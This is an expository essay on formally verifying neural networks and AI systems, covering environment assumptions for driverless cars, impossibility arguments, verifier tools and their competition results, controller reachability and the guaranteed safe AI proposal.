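Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem the "embedding gap". An embedding e turns things in the world into numbers, the network f turns those numbers into other numbers, and an "unembedding" u turns the result back into something meaningful. A neural network verifier proves facts about f, but the car's behavior depends on u(f(e(street))). In the aircraft example, e consists of a few measurements. For a camera, it includes the lens, the light, the rain and the pedestrian's clothes, and nobody has a complete formula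 for that.

The end-to-end approach still helps because assumption A is narrower than "the network recognises every pedestrian", and engineers can test it on a track with dummies and a tape measure. But these tests give a failure rate, and the proof is valid only if A always holds.

### An open street has no complete list of variables

A street is harder to model than the narrow interface of a device driver. Seshia and colleagues write that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables, let alone all the ways they can behave. A model of the street might include the position and speed of every pedestrian but omit low sun that blinds the camera, wet leaves that lengthen the braking distance, or a person who is lying down or carrying a mattress.

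For device drivers, the solution was to over-approximate the environment. Doing the same for a car could mean that E lets any pedestrian step off the kerb at any moment. A pedestrian one metre from the car's path who walks at 1.5 metres a second will be in it after 0.7 seconds. If they set off when the car is 15 metres away, the car cannot stop in time, because it needs 20.7 metres. The model checker therefore returns NO for this car and for any other that passes people at that speed with similar brakes. To get a YES, the car would have to drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

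These counterexamples are also harder to dismiss than the false alarms from a device driver. An engineer can look up whether an operating system ever makes a particular call, but cannot rule out a pedestrian stepping out without looking, because some pedestrians do. Most of the reported failures are possible but very unlikely, and a model that only separates the possible from the impossible cannot represent how unlikely they are.

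Narrowing E gets rid of the alarms. If pedestrians cross only at marked crossings, and never when a car is within 30 metres, the answer for a car that satisfies A may well be YES. But the proof holds only under those assumptions, and pedestrians on real streets don't always behave that way.

Between these extremes, engineers can assign probabilities to what people do and prove that a collision is unlikely. These probabilities have to come from data, and Seshia and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to the data's quality. They want the model to include any uncertainty in the learned probabilities. They also suggest designing the car to monitor the assumptions behind its proof while it drives.

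Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied how often researchers state such assumptions in work on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment such as cars and robots. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance while a system runs) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They used grounded theory, developing their categories from the texts instead of fixing them in advance. They labelled passages, then merged and split the labels until new passages fitted without further changes. This produced 14 labels for assumptions, which they sorted into four groups. The table shows each group's share of the 637 labels they assigned (one assumption could have several), with an illustration from the braking car.

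| Group | Share | What it might be for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The braking formula is accurate enough |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres a second |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes can deliver 7 metres per second squared |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The network reports everyone within 23 metres |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for performance or feasibility (whether a workable plan exists). The papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even though such networks are common in these systems. Some papers were more careful, including one that proved its safety guarantee on the explicit condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing.

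Li and colleagues discuss the limits of their study. They labelled the passages by hand and double-checked only a sample. They may have counted some assumptions about sensors under the broad label "system abstraction", and their search probably favoured papers on modelling and verification. Some authors may also have left out assumptions for lack of space. The 8.5% therefore describes what researchers wrote down. The engineers of a real car may know much more about its camera, but people outside the team can't check assumptions that the team hasn't stated.

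### One input, two right answers

Sometimes the right output depends on the missing variable. A person at the kerb, facing the road, may be waiting for a bus or about to cross, and the image can be the same in both cases. Braking hard is right if the person is about to cross, but dangerous if they are waiting for a bus and a lorry is close behind.

Medicine has a version of this that can be put in numbers. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a patient has a disease, and the software reports "positive" above some threshold. If acting on a positive result brings a benefit B to a patient who is ill and does harm H to one who is not, acting is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)H, which means:

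p > H / (H + B)

In a clinic where "positive" leads to a cheap blood test, B might be 19 times H, so the threshold is 5%. In a hospital where "positive" leads directly to a risky operation, B might equal H, so the threshold is 50%. For a patient with p = 20%, "positive" is therefore right in the clinic and wrong in the hospital, even though the model and the patient's data are the same.

As with the dented car door, the specification has to include the context c as well as the input x and the output y, so Φ(x, y) becomes Φ(x, c, y). This is easy when c is known and the possible contexts are few. The hospital and the clinic can each set their own threshold, and a verifier can check both.

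A chatbot often does not receive c. Suppose a nurse checking a prescription and a user thinking about suicide type the same question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The nurse needs the figure, while the other user needs a different reply. If the chatbot receives only the text, no rule that maps questions to answers can give both users the best answer. Its designers could require a reply that is acceptable for every possible user, but this is over-approximation again, and the nurse may not get the figure.

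The end-to-end approach does not help much here either, because a conversation has no obvious counterpart to the distance between a car and an object. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that it is harder to identify and formalise properties for models that generate text or images than for models that classify. A hand-written set of rules for answering medical questions would also face the problem of context dependence, but people use learning systems for many more tasks of this kind.

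### Known parameters without stated purposes

S looks like the easiest input, because the network's parameters are in a file and an engineer can read each one exactly. Even so, Cordeiro and colleagues report that verification tools may treat parameters as real numbers while the running network uses rounded ones, and that ONNX, the file format most verifiers expect, has no formal semantics. Engineers can repair gaps like these, and the same problem affects C and Java.

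The greater difficulty is that the parts of a network have no stated purposes. The proof about the repaired printer depended on an invariant that somebody could think of because the rules were written to make it true. If a function in a large program is supposed to return a sorted list, an engineer can prove once that it does, then rely on that wherever the program calls the function. Khlaaf and Ryan explain that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. They compare what happens in ordinary software and in a network when a loop reads data from outside an array. In ordinary software, the purpose of the loop and the array is usually fairly clear, so an engineer can judge what the fault will affect, whereas in a network the bad value may change the classification or make no difference.

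A verifier therefore cannot divide the car's network into a part that finds legs and a part that finds heads and check each against its own specification. It has to work on the whole network or find useful intermediate facts by itself. This is one reason verified networks are much smaller than the largest language models.

The system S may also change. Editing one function of an ordinary program often leaves the proofs about its other functions valid, but retraining can alter every parameter at once, so no part of the old proof is guaranteed to hold.

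### Do impossibility theorems explain the difference?

Some authors argue that the problem is deeper because verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm for certifying the safety of a sufficiently general AI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem (1953). According to this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

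An example from Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows why, and it is easy to adapt to the car. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A braking program could check the even numbers one by one in the background and disable the brakes if it found an exception. This program would be safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so an algorithm that could judge every program would also have to settle the conjecture and countless similar problems.

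But the program in this example is a few lines of ordinary code with no learned components. Undecidability applies to every general-purpose programming language, including those used for device drivers, yet engineers still verify drivers. They can because the theorem rules out an algorithm that judges all programs correctly, while an engineer needs an answer about only one program and can rewrite it if the verifier gets stuck. Undecidability therefore cannot explain why learning systems are harder to verify than drivers.

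Several results support this reply. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable, but point out that developers can build systems from operations already proved to be aligned. Pérez-Acle's examples include the Linux kernel's verifier for small add-on programs, which admits only those it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one, leaving aside programs whose behaviour could not be established. Someone can always write a program that defeats the checker, but hard cases were rare among these random programs, which do not closely resemble real software.

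An algorithm can always decide whether any permitted input to the car's network leads to a given kind of output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, studied this question for networks of ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Once we fix which units output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. An algorithm can therefore try every combination and will always finish, but 100 units already have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

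A comparable question arises for transformers, the networks behind chatbots. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that it is undecidable in general for one type of transformer. It becomes decidable if the length of the input is limited, though answering it may still take a great deal of computation. For practically motivated types, it is also decidable if numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on real computers.

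Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system is decidable in principle and extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. But the designers of a particular car could make it reject any new network that fails a fixed check, so the property the check establishes would survive every update. Gumbau Mezquita would rightly say that this gives up some generality, though a car can do without it.

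A different argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million zeros have low complexity and a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem is that a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form

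P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

once n is large enough. The proof supposes that the system could do so. A short program could then go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form and print the x in it. The length of this program is a constant plus roughly the number of digits in n, which for large n is far less than n. So x would have a short description after all, which contradicts K(x) > n.

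This proof is correct, but it does not depend on P(x). The formal system fails because it cannot prove K(x) > n, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in the 1970s. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity does not follow, because a verifier has to prove only P(x), not anything about K(x). For example, half of all strings satisfy the policy "the last bit of x is 0", so it meets Hasan's condition that compliant cases be plentiful. A verifier can check any string against this policy by reading one bit, however complex the rest is. Similarly, checking that the car braked whenever the reported distance was under 23 metres only requires comparing two numbers, even if the image was as random as coin tosses.

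The size of n in such theorems also does not measure how complex an AI system a verifier can handle. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, showed that the limit depends on the arbitrary choice of how to number the possible programs. For any given formal system, some numbering makes the limit zero.

### What a faster prover would change

Many of the obstacles above are obstacles of scale, which would disappear if engineers had a prover that could instantly answer any precisely stated mathematical question that has an answer. The 2¹⁰⁰ combinations would not matter, and engineers would not need to divide the network into parts with stated purposes. After each retraining, they could repeat their questions. Real provers are nowhere near this good, but AI has already reduced some proofs about ordinary code from years of work to weeks, so it is reasonable to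 expect these obstacles to shrink.

Even with a faster prover, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. They would need to state what counts as a person, how a person in the rain affects the camera's image, and what people in the street might do. For a chatbot, they would need to state which reply suits which user. A faster prover does not supply this information, because it is about the world or what people want. An AI system could suggest definitions and models, but somebody would still have to compare them with real streets and decide whether they are acceptable.

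Changing the task can reduce obstacles of meaning. On a fenced track, a driverless shuttle can stop for anything that interrupts a light beam across the track, so it does not need to recognise pedestrians. A program can read the value of "the beam is interrupted", just as it can read the value of "process 1 is printing". The engineers still have to assume that the fence is intact and the beam is at the right height, but they can inspect both. However, the shuttle can only run on fenced tracks.

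## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Once training has ended and its parameters are fixed, a neural network is a mathematical function, and a computer can prove facts about it. Tools for this purpose, called neural network verifiers, check statements of the following form:

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y

For the aircraft controller ACAS Xu, the input set X might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and the output set Y every output that does not advise "clear of conflict". For an image classifier, X usually contains one photograph and all slightly altered copies of it, and Y contains the outputs that leave the label unchanged. Engineers have to describe X and Y in numbers, so a verifier cannot check a property such as "the network recognises pedestrians".

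### A proof small enough to do by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The claim is that f is never greater than 1.

The quickest method is to calculate an interval for each part of the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at once. That is impossible, since x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

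Splitting the problem into two cases proves the claim:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs 0. The sum is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

A unit is undecided if its input can be positive for some points in the region and negative for others. In this example one comparison decides both units, but in general k undecided units can produce 2ᵏ cases. The number of undecided units depends on the region as well as the network. If x₁ lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so both units are decided and the region doesn't need to be split into cases.

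### From exact solving to linear bounds

In 2017, Guy Katz and four colleagues published Reluplex, an early solver for such problems. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, with rules for ReLU units. Reluplex splits a unit into two cases only when the other rules do not settle the question, so it usually avoids most of the 2ᵏ cases.

Its main test was ACAS Xu, a system of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. The current benchmark has ten properties. Four are checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, recall that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit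 of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The leading tools now rely on linear bound propagation. Instead of giving each unit an interval, they enclose it between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Applying the upper line to both units of the example gives:

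f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

This proves the claim without any splitting. The lines keep x₁ and x₂ in the formula, so these variables cancel, whereas the intervals lost the information that both units have the same inputs.

The lower bound depends on the slope α chosen for each unit. With a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the bound is f ≥ x₁ − x₂, which could be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the terms cancel and the bound is f ≥ 0, which is exact. A tool can search for the best slopes automatically, much as training searches for good parameters.

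Sometimes even the best lines are too loose. The network g = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) outputs 0 for every input, but the best upper bound from such lines is 1. To prove that g is at most 0.5, a tool has to split again, using a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a bound for the whole region. If it is good enough, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. If there is one, report it and stop.
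3. Otherwise, split an undecided unit into its two cases, or cut the range of one input in half, and repeat the procedure for each part.

For g, splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives two parts, each with a bound of exactly 0. The method resembles abstraction refinement in model checking. For ReLU networks, branch and bound can eventually settle every case, but it may take too long to be practical.

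The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to extra variables that include the assumption behind each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, when calculating the bounds. The tool runs on graphics processors, which can handle many parts of the problem at once. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a recent addition that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this can more than halve the problem size and running time when verifying the stability of certain controllers.

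### Results of the verification competitions

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, gives the best overview of what they can do. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing if it runs out of time, and −150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 guesses in 16 are right. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and they run all tools on rented machines of equal cost.

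The competition's regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools. The table shows the seven tools ranked in 2025 and the newcomer that came second in 2026.

| Tool | Score 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Instances settled 2025 | Score 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Instances settled 2026 |
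|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |

In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled every instance in at least ten of the 16 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. It settled 85% of the instances in a benchmark of small image classifiers and 64.5% in CIFAR-100, which uses larger classifiers with 100 classes. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

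The 94% success rate applies to this set of benchmarks, not to neural networks in general. Nearly a third of the 2026 instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small text classifiers that α,β-CROWN had already solved completely in 2025. Participants also vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track. Some benchmarks, though, are harder than a random sample because their designers removed the easy cases. The benchmarks also changed between 2025 and 2026, so comparing the two years' totals does not measure progress.

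SuperSimple, one of the 2026 entries, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It looks for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but never splits a problem into smaller ones. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of this gap may be due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck came second, although Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in only two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. AI wrote the verifier itself for Vibecheck, whereas in the projects on ordinary code it wrote proofs that a small kernel then checked.

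Most verifiers have no such kernel. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers usually discover a mistake only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026 they counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and SAT ReLU contains networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of calculating guaranteed bounds, received 33 penalties on the 100 SAT ReLU instances in 2025.

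Rounding also causes problems. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Many verifiers ignore rounding, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the deployed program. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in these benchmarks has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the following selection shows that the difficulty of verifying a network is not proportional to its size.

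| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (text classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | extended track |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | extended track |

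The largest cGAN network has about 18 times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 network, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the cGAN instances. A cGAN network generates a picture of a vehicle from only five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. Halving each input's range gives 2⁵ = 32 smaller regions, which a computer can check one by one. With CIFAR-100's 3,072 inputs, the same step gives 2³⁰⁷² regions, so a tool has to split units instead. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple bound could verify.

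The strength of a proof also depends on the size of the input region it covers. VGGNet16 takes 150,528 numbers as input, but some of its properties let only a single pixel change. A proof that covers changes to one pixel shows much less than a proof covering changes to the whole image would.

Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be harder to verify than the other. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites an existing network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided units. This doesn't change whether a property holds, but proving it takes more work.

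The vision transformers are interesting because chatbots are also built on transformers. To make them verifiable, the designers reduced them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The resulting models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times as large as these models.

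### A network inside a control loop

In these benchmarks, a verifier usually examines one pass through the network. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it receives next. To verify such a system, a tool calculates its reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time:

1. Start with the set of all permitted initial states.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's output over that set.
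3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the system could reach before the controller next acts.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new set.

If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period examined. Symbolic search in model checking uses the same idea, but here positions and speeds vary continuously, so the tool has to over-approximate each set with a simple shape. Some of the excess carries over to the next step, and the sets can grow too large to prove safety.

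*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools tried 12 problems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls the speed of a car. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car, travelling at about 30 metres a second, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres in total at the initial speed. The controller acts every tenth of a second for five seconds, so the tools have to follow 50 steps. All four proved the property, the slowest in 3.2 seconds.

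Other problems were much harder. In one, a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, has to rise to a given height and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial states into 1,024 parts and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only after the range of each of the six uncertain initial values was cut to a hundredth of its original size, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume of initial states. No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew uncontrollably.

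The VerticalCAS problem extends collision avoidance to a whole encounter. An aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. Every second a network advises the pilot, who then chooses among several permitted accelerations. The property to be proved is that the aircraft do not come within 100 feet of each other vertically during the next ten seconds. When the initial descent is 22.5 feet a second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the property for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, and find a violation for a pilot who always chooses the worst one. The networks are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because the environment model assumes a different pilot.

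The assumed timing of a controller's actions can also reverse a verification result. Three of the tools proved that a controller keeps a pendulum within a given range if it acts at fixed intervals. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails to keep the pendulum in range.

Engineers can also make a controller easier to verify by training it differently. In one navigation problem, two networks of the same size each steer a robot around an obstacle to its goal. One was trained in the usual way, and the other with a method that accounts for uncertainty about the robot's state. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

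All these controllers are small, with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools settled essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

### What a proved property means

The most commonly proved property of image classifiers is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for one particular image and every slightly altered copy of it. That answer can still be wrong. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of local robustness shows that it will make the same mistake for every slightly altered copy of that picture.

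Researchers partly deal with this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label is stable. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that were trained to be robust and that classify small photographs into ten classes.

| Permitted change to each colour value (out of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
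|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

A change of 8 out of 255 is hard to notice, yet the network trained to withstand it misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. Checking also takes a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 properties across six such networks, and 14% for one of the networks.

Certified accuracy also depends on labelled test images, so it does not cover unlabelled photographs. The regions can be tiny too. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the properties concern camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of a four-thousandth of a degree. A real robot's camera moves much further than that between frames.

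What can be proved about a trained neural network is limited by what researchers can specify. According to the review *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), researchers generally try to prove robustness, consistency (similar inputs give similar outputs) and certain safety properties, such as that a person's gender does not affect the result, rather than functional correctness. The review compares twelve approaches that apply model checking itself to networks, some of which first convert the network into a finite state machine. Their test cases include handwritten digits, the classic iris flower dataset and randomly generated networks.

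Properties of controllers can be more useful to prove, because a controller's inputs and outputs have physical meanings. For example, passengers care whether cars stay a minimum distance apart. A proof that they do depends on the equations of motion and on the controller receiving accurate measurements, which a neural network that processes camera images may not provide.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, systematically reviewed the wider field. They searched four digital libraries and found 46 eligible studies published from 2020 to mid-2025. Besides the methods described here, these include shielding, which blocks unsafe actions while a system runs. Newcomb and Ochoa identify three persistent gaps: methods do not scale to large and complex models, verification is poorly integrated with training, and few studies validate their results in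 the real world. Their criteria excluded cybersecurity and work not published in a journal, conference or workshop, so 46 understates the amount of research. The competition results, however, support their finding about scale.

### Proofs of average performance

A proof can also concern how often a network is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy. They did this using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's parameters which algorithm it has learned.

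With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this becomes impractical for longer lists. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. Suppose that its attention mechanism, which decides how much weight each number receives, favours larger numbers, and that the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. A program can then check how strongly the network favours the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs, and combine the results into a bound on the network's accuracy across all the lists.

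The shorter proof gives a weaker result because it has to assume the worst about everything the explanation of the network leaves out. The true accuracy might be close to 100% while the proved bound is much lower. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore evidence that the explanation is right.

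The main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks is that small deviations from the explanation add up. In reality many of them cancel out, but a proof that assumes the worst about each one does not account for this. The method also needs a definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest number in a list but not for writing a helpful reply.

### Language models

The safeNLP benchmark shows the extent to which the competition's methods currently apply to language. Its networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose. The designers generated variants of a sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers, which the designers shortened to 30 numbers. The region X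 is the smallest box that contains all the resulting points, and the property to be proved is that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample may be a false alarm, since many points in a box do not correspond to any sentence. A proof may not cover every way of asking the question, because a user may phrase it in a way that falls outside the box. It also covers only the final 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger model that turned the sentence into numbers. The designers suggest using such verified classifiers to screen the inputs to a larger system.

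Proving something about a chatbot's whole reply is much harder. If each word in a 20-word question has five possible substitutes, there are 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, versions of the question. The model also generates its reply piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so uncertainty accumulates as it does in a control loop, but with a far larger network. Researchers have started on parts of this problem. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a way of representing sets of possible values, for example as intervals.

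Where proof is not feasible, some tools compute statistical bounds, which are estimated from sampled inputs and hold with a stated probability. Unlike a proof, these bounds allow exceptions. NNV includes such a method for larger networks. In the 2025 competition, it reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held, more than any other tool, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. These counts add up to 219, so the two tools must have disagreed about at least 19 properties. The strict scoring did not penalise NNV for this, but when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one in a million for rounding errors, they counted 19 of NNV's results as incorrect. A statistical method could explain the disagreement, because nearly all altered copies of an image can keep their label even when a thorough search finds one that does not.

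## Can a formal model of the world extend proof to general AI?

Neural network verifiers prove facts about a network's outputs, but people mostly care about what those outputs cause. For a general-purpose AI system, an output might be a computer program, medical advice or a plan for running a power grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a mathematical model of the part of the world that the outputs affect, so that proofs can cover outcomes too. This is a much more ambitious version of the question S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, which is whether a system S in an environment E satisfies a specification Φ. The paper's 17 authors include Seshia, Russell and Wing.

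### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- The **world model** predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. It plays the role of E.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It plays the role of Φ.
- The **verifier** establishes how well the AI, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model. It also supplies evidence that other people can check.

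The guarantee can be a probability instead of a yes or no. In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to the AI's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model m. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, which must lie within a permitted range. If the AI controls a dam, for example, ψ could be the probability that the reservoir overflows within a year, and society might accept at most one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such limits to collective deliberation.

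For each state of the world and each action, m returns a set of probability distributions, so it can express two kinds of uncertainty. If records show that heavy storms come on 2% of days, one distribution can express that. If nobody knows how likely an operator is to ignore an alarm, the set can include every probability from 0 to 1, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Economists call the second kind "Knightian" uncertainty.

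The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges rely on intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
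| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. An ordinary formal proof is at level 9, with a bound of zero. The highest world-model level uses no world model, because the property holds in every possible world. Specifications at level 4 can use trained networks to define concepts that are hard to write down, such as "person". This avoids having to define a pedestrian in pixels, but the proof then depends on how a network defines "person".

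"Harm" is even harder to define. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. Whether an action counts as harmful can therefore depend on the choice of default. Suppose a lender turns down an applicant who would have been better off with the loan. The refusal did no harm if the default is life without the loan, but it did if the default is life with it. A verifier can apply either definition, but people have to choose which one it uses.

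### Checking the plan instead of the planner

A verifier can examine each plan the AI proposes, rather than the AI itself, and let through only the plans it can prove acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the AI can then remain uninterpretable. Nobody has to trust the AI, just as nobody has to trust a model that writes proofs for a kernel to check.

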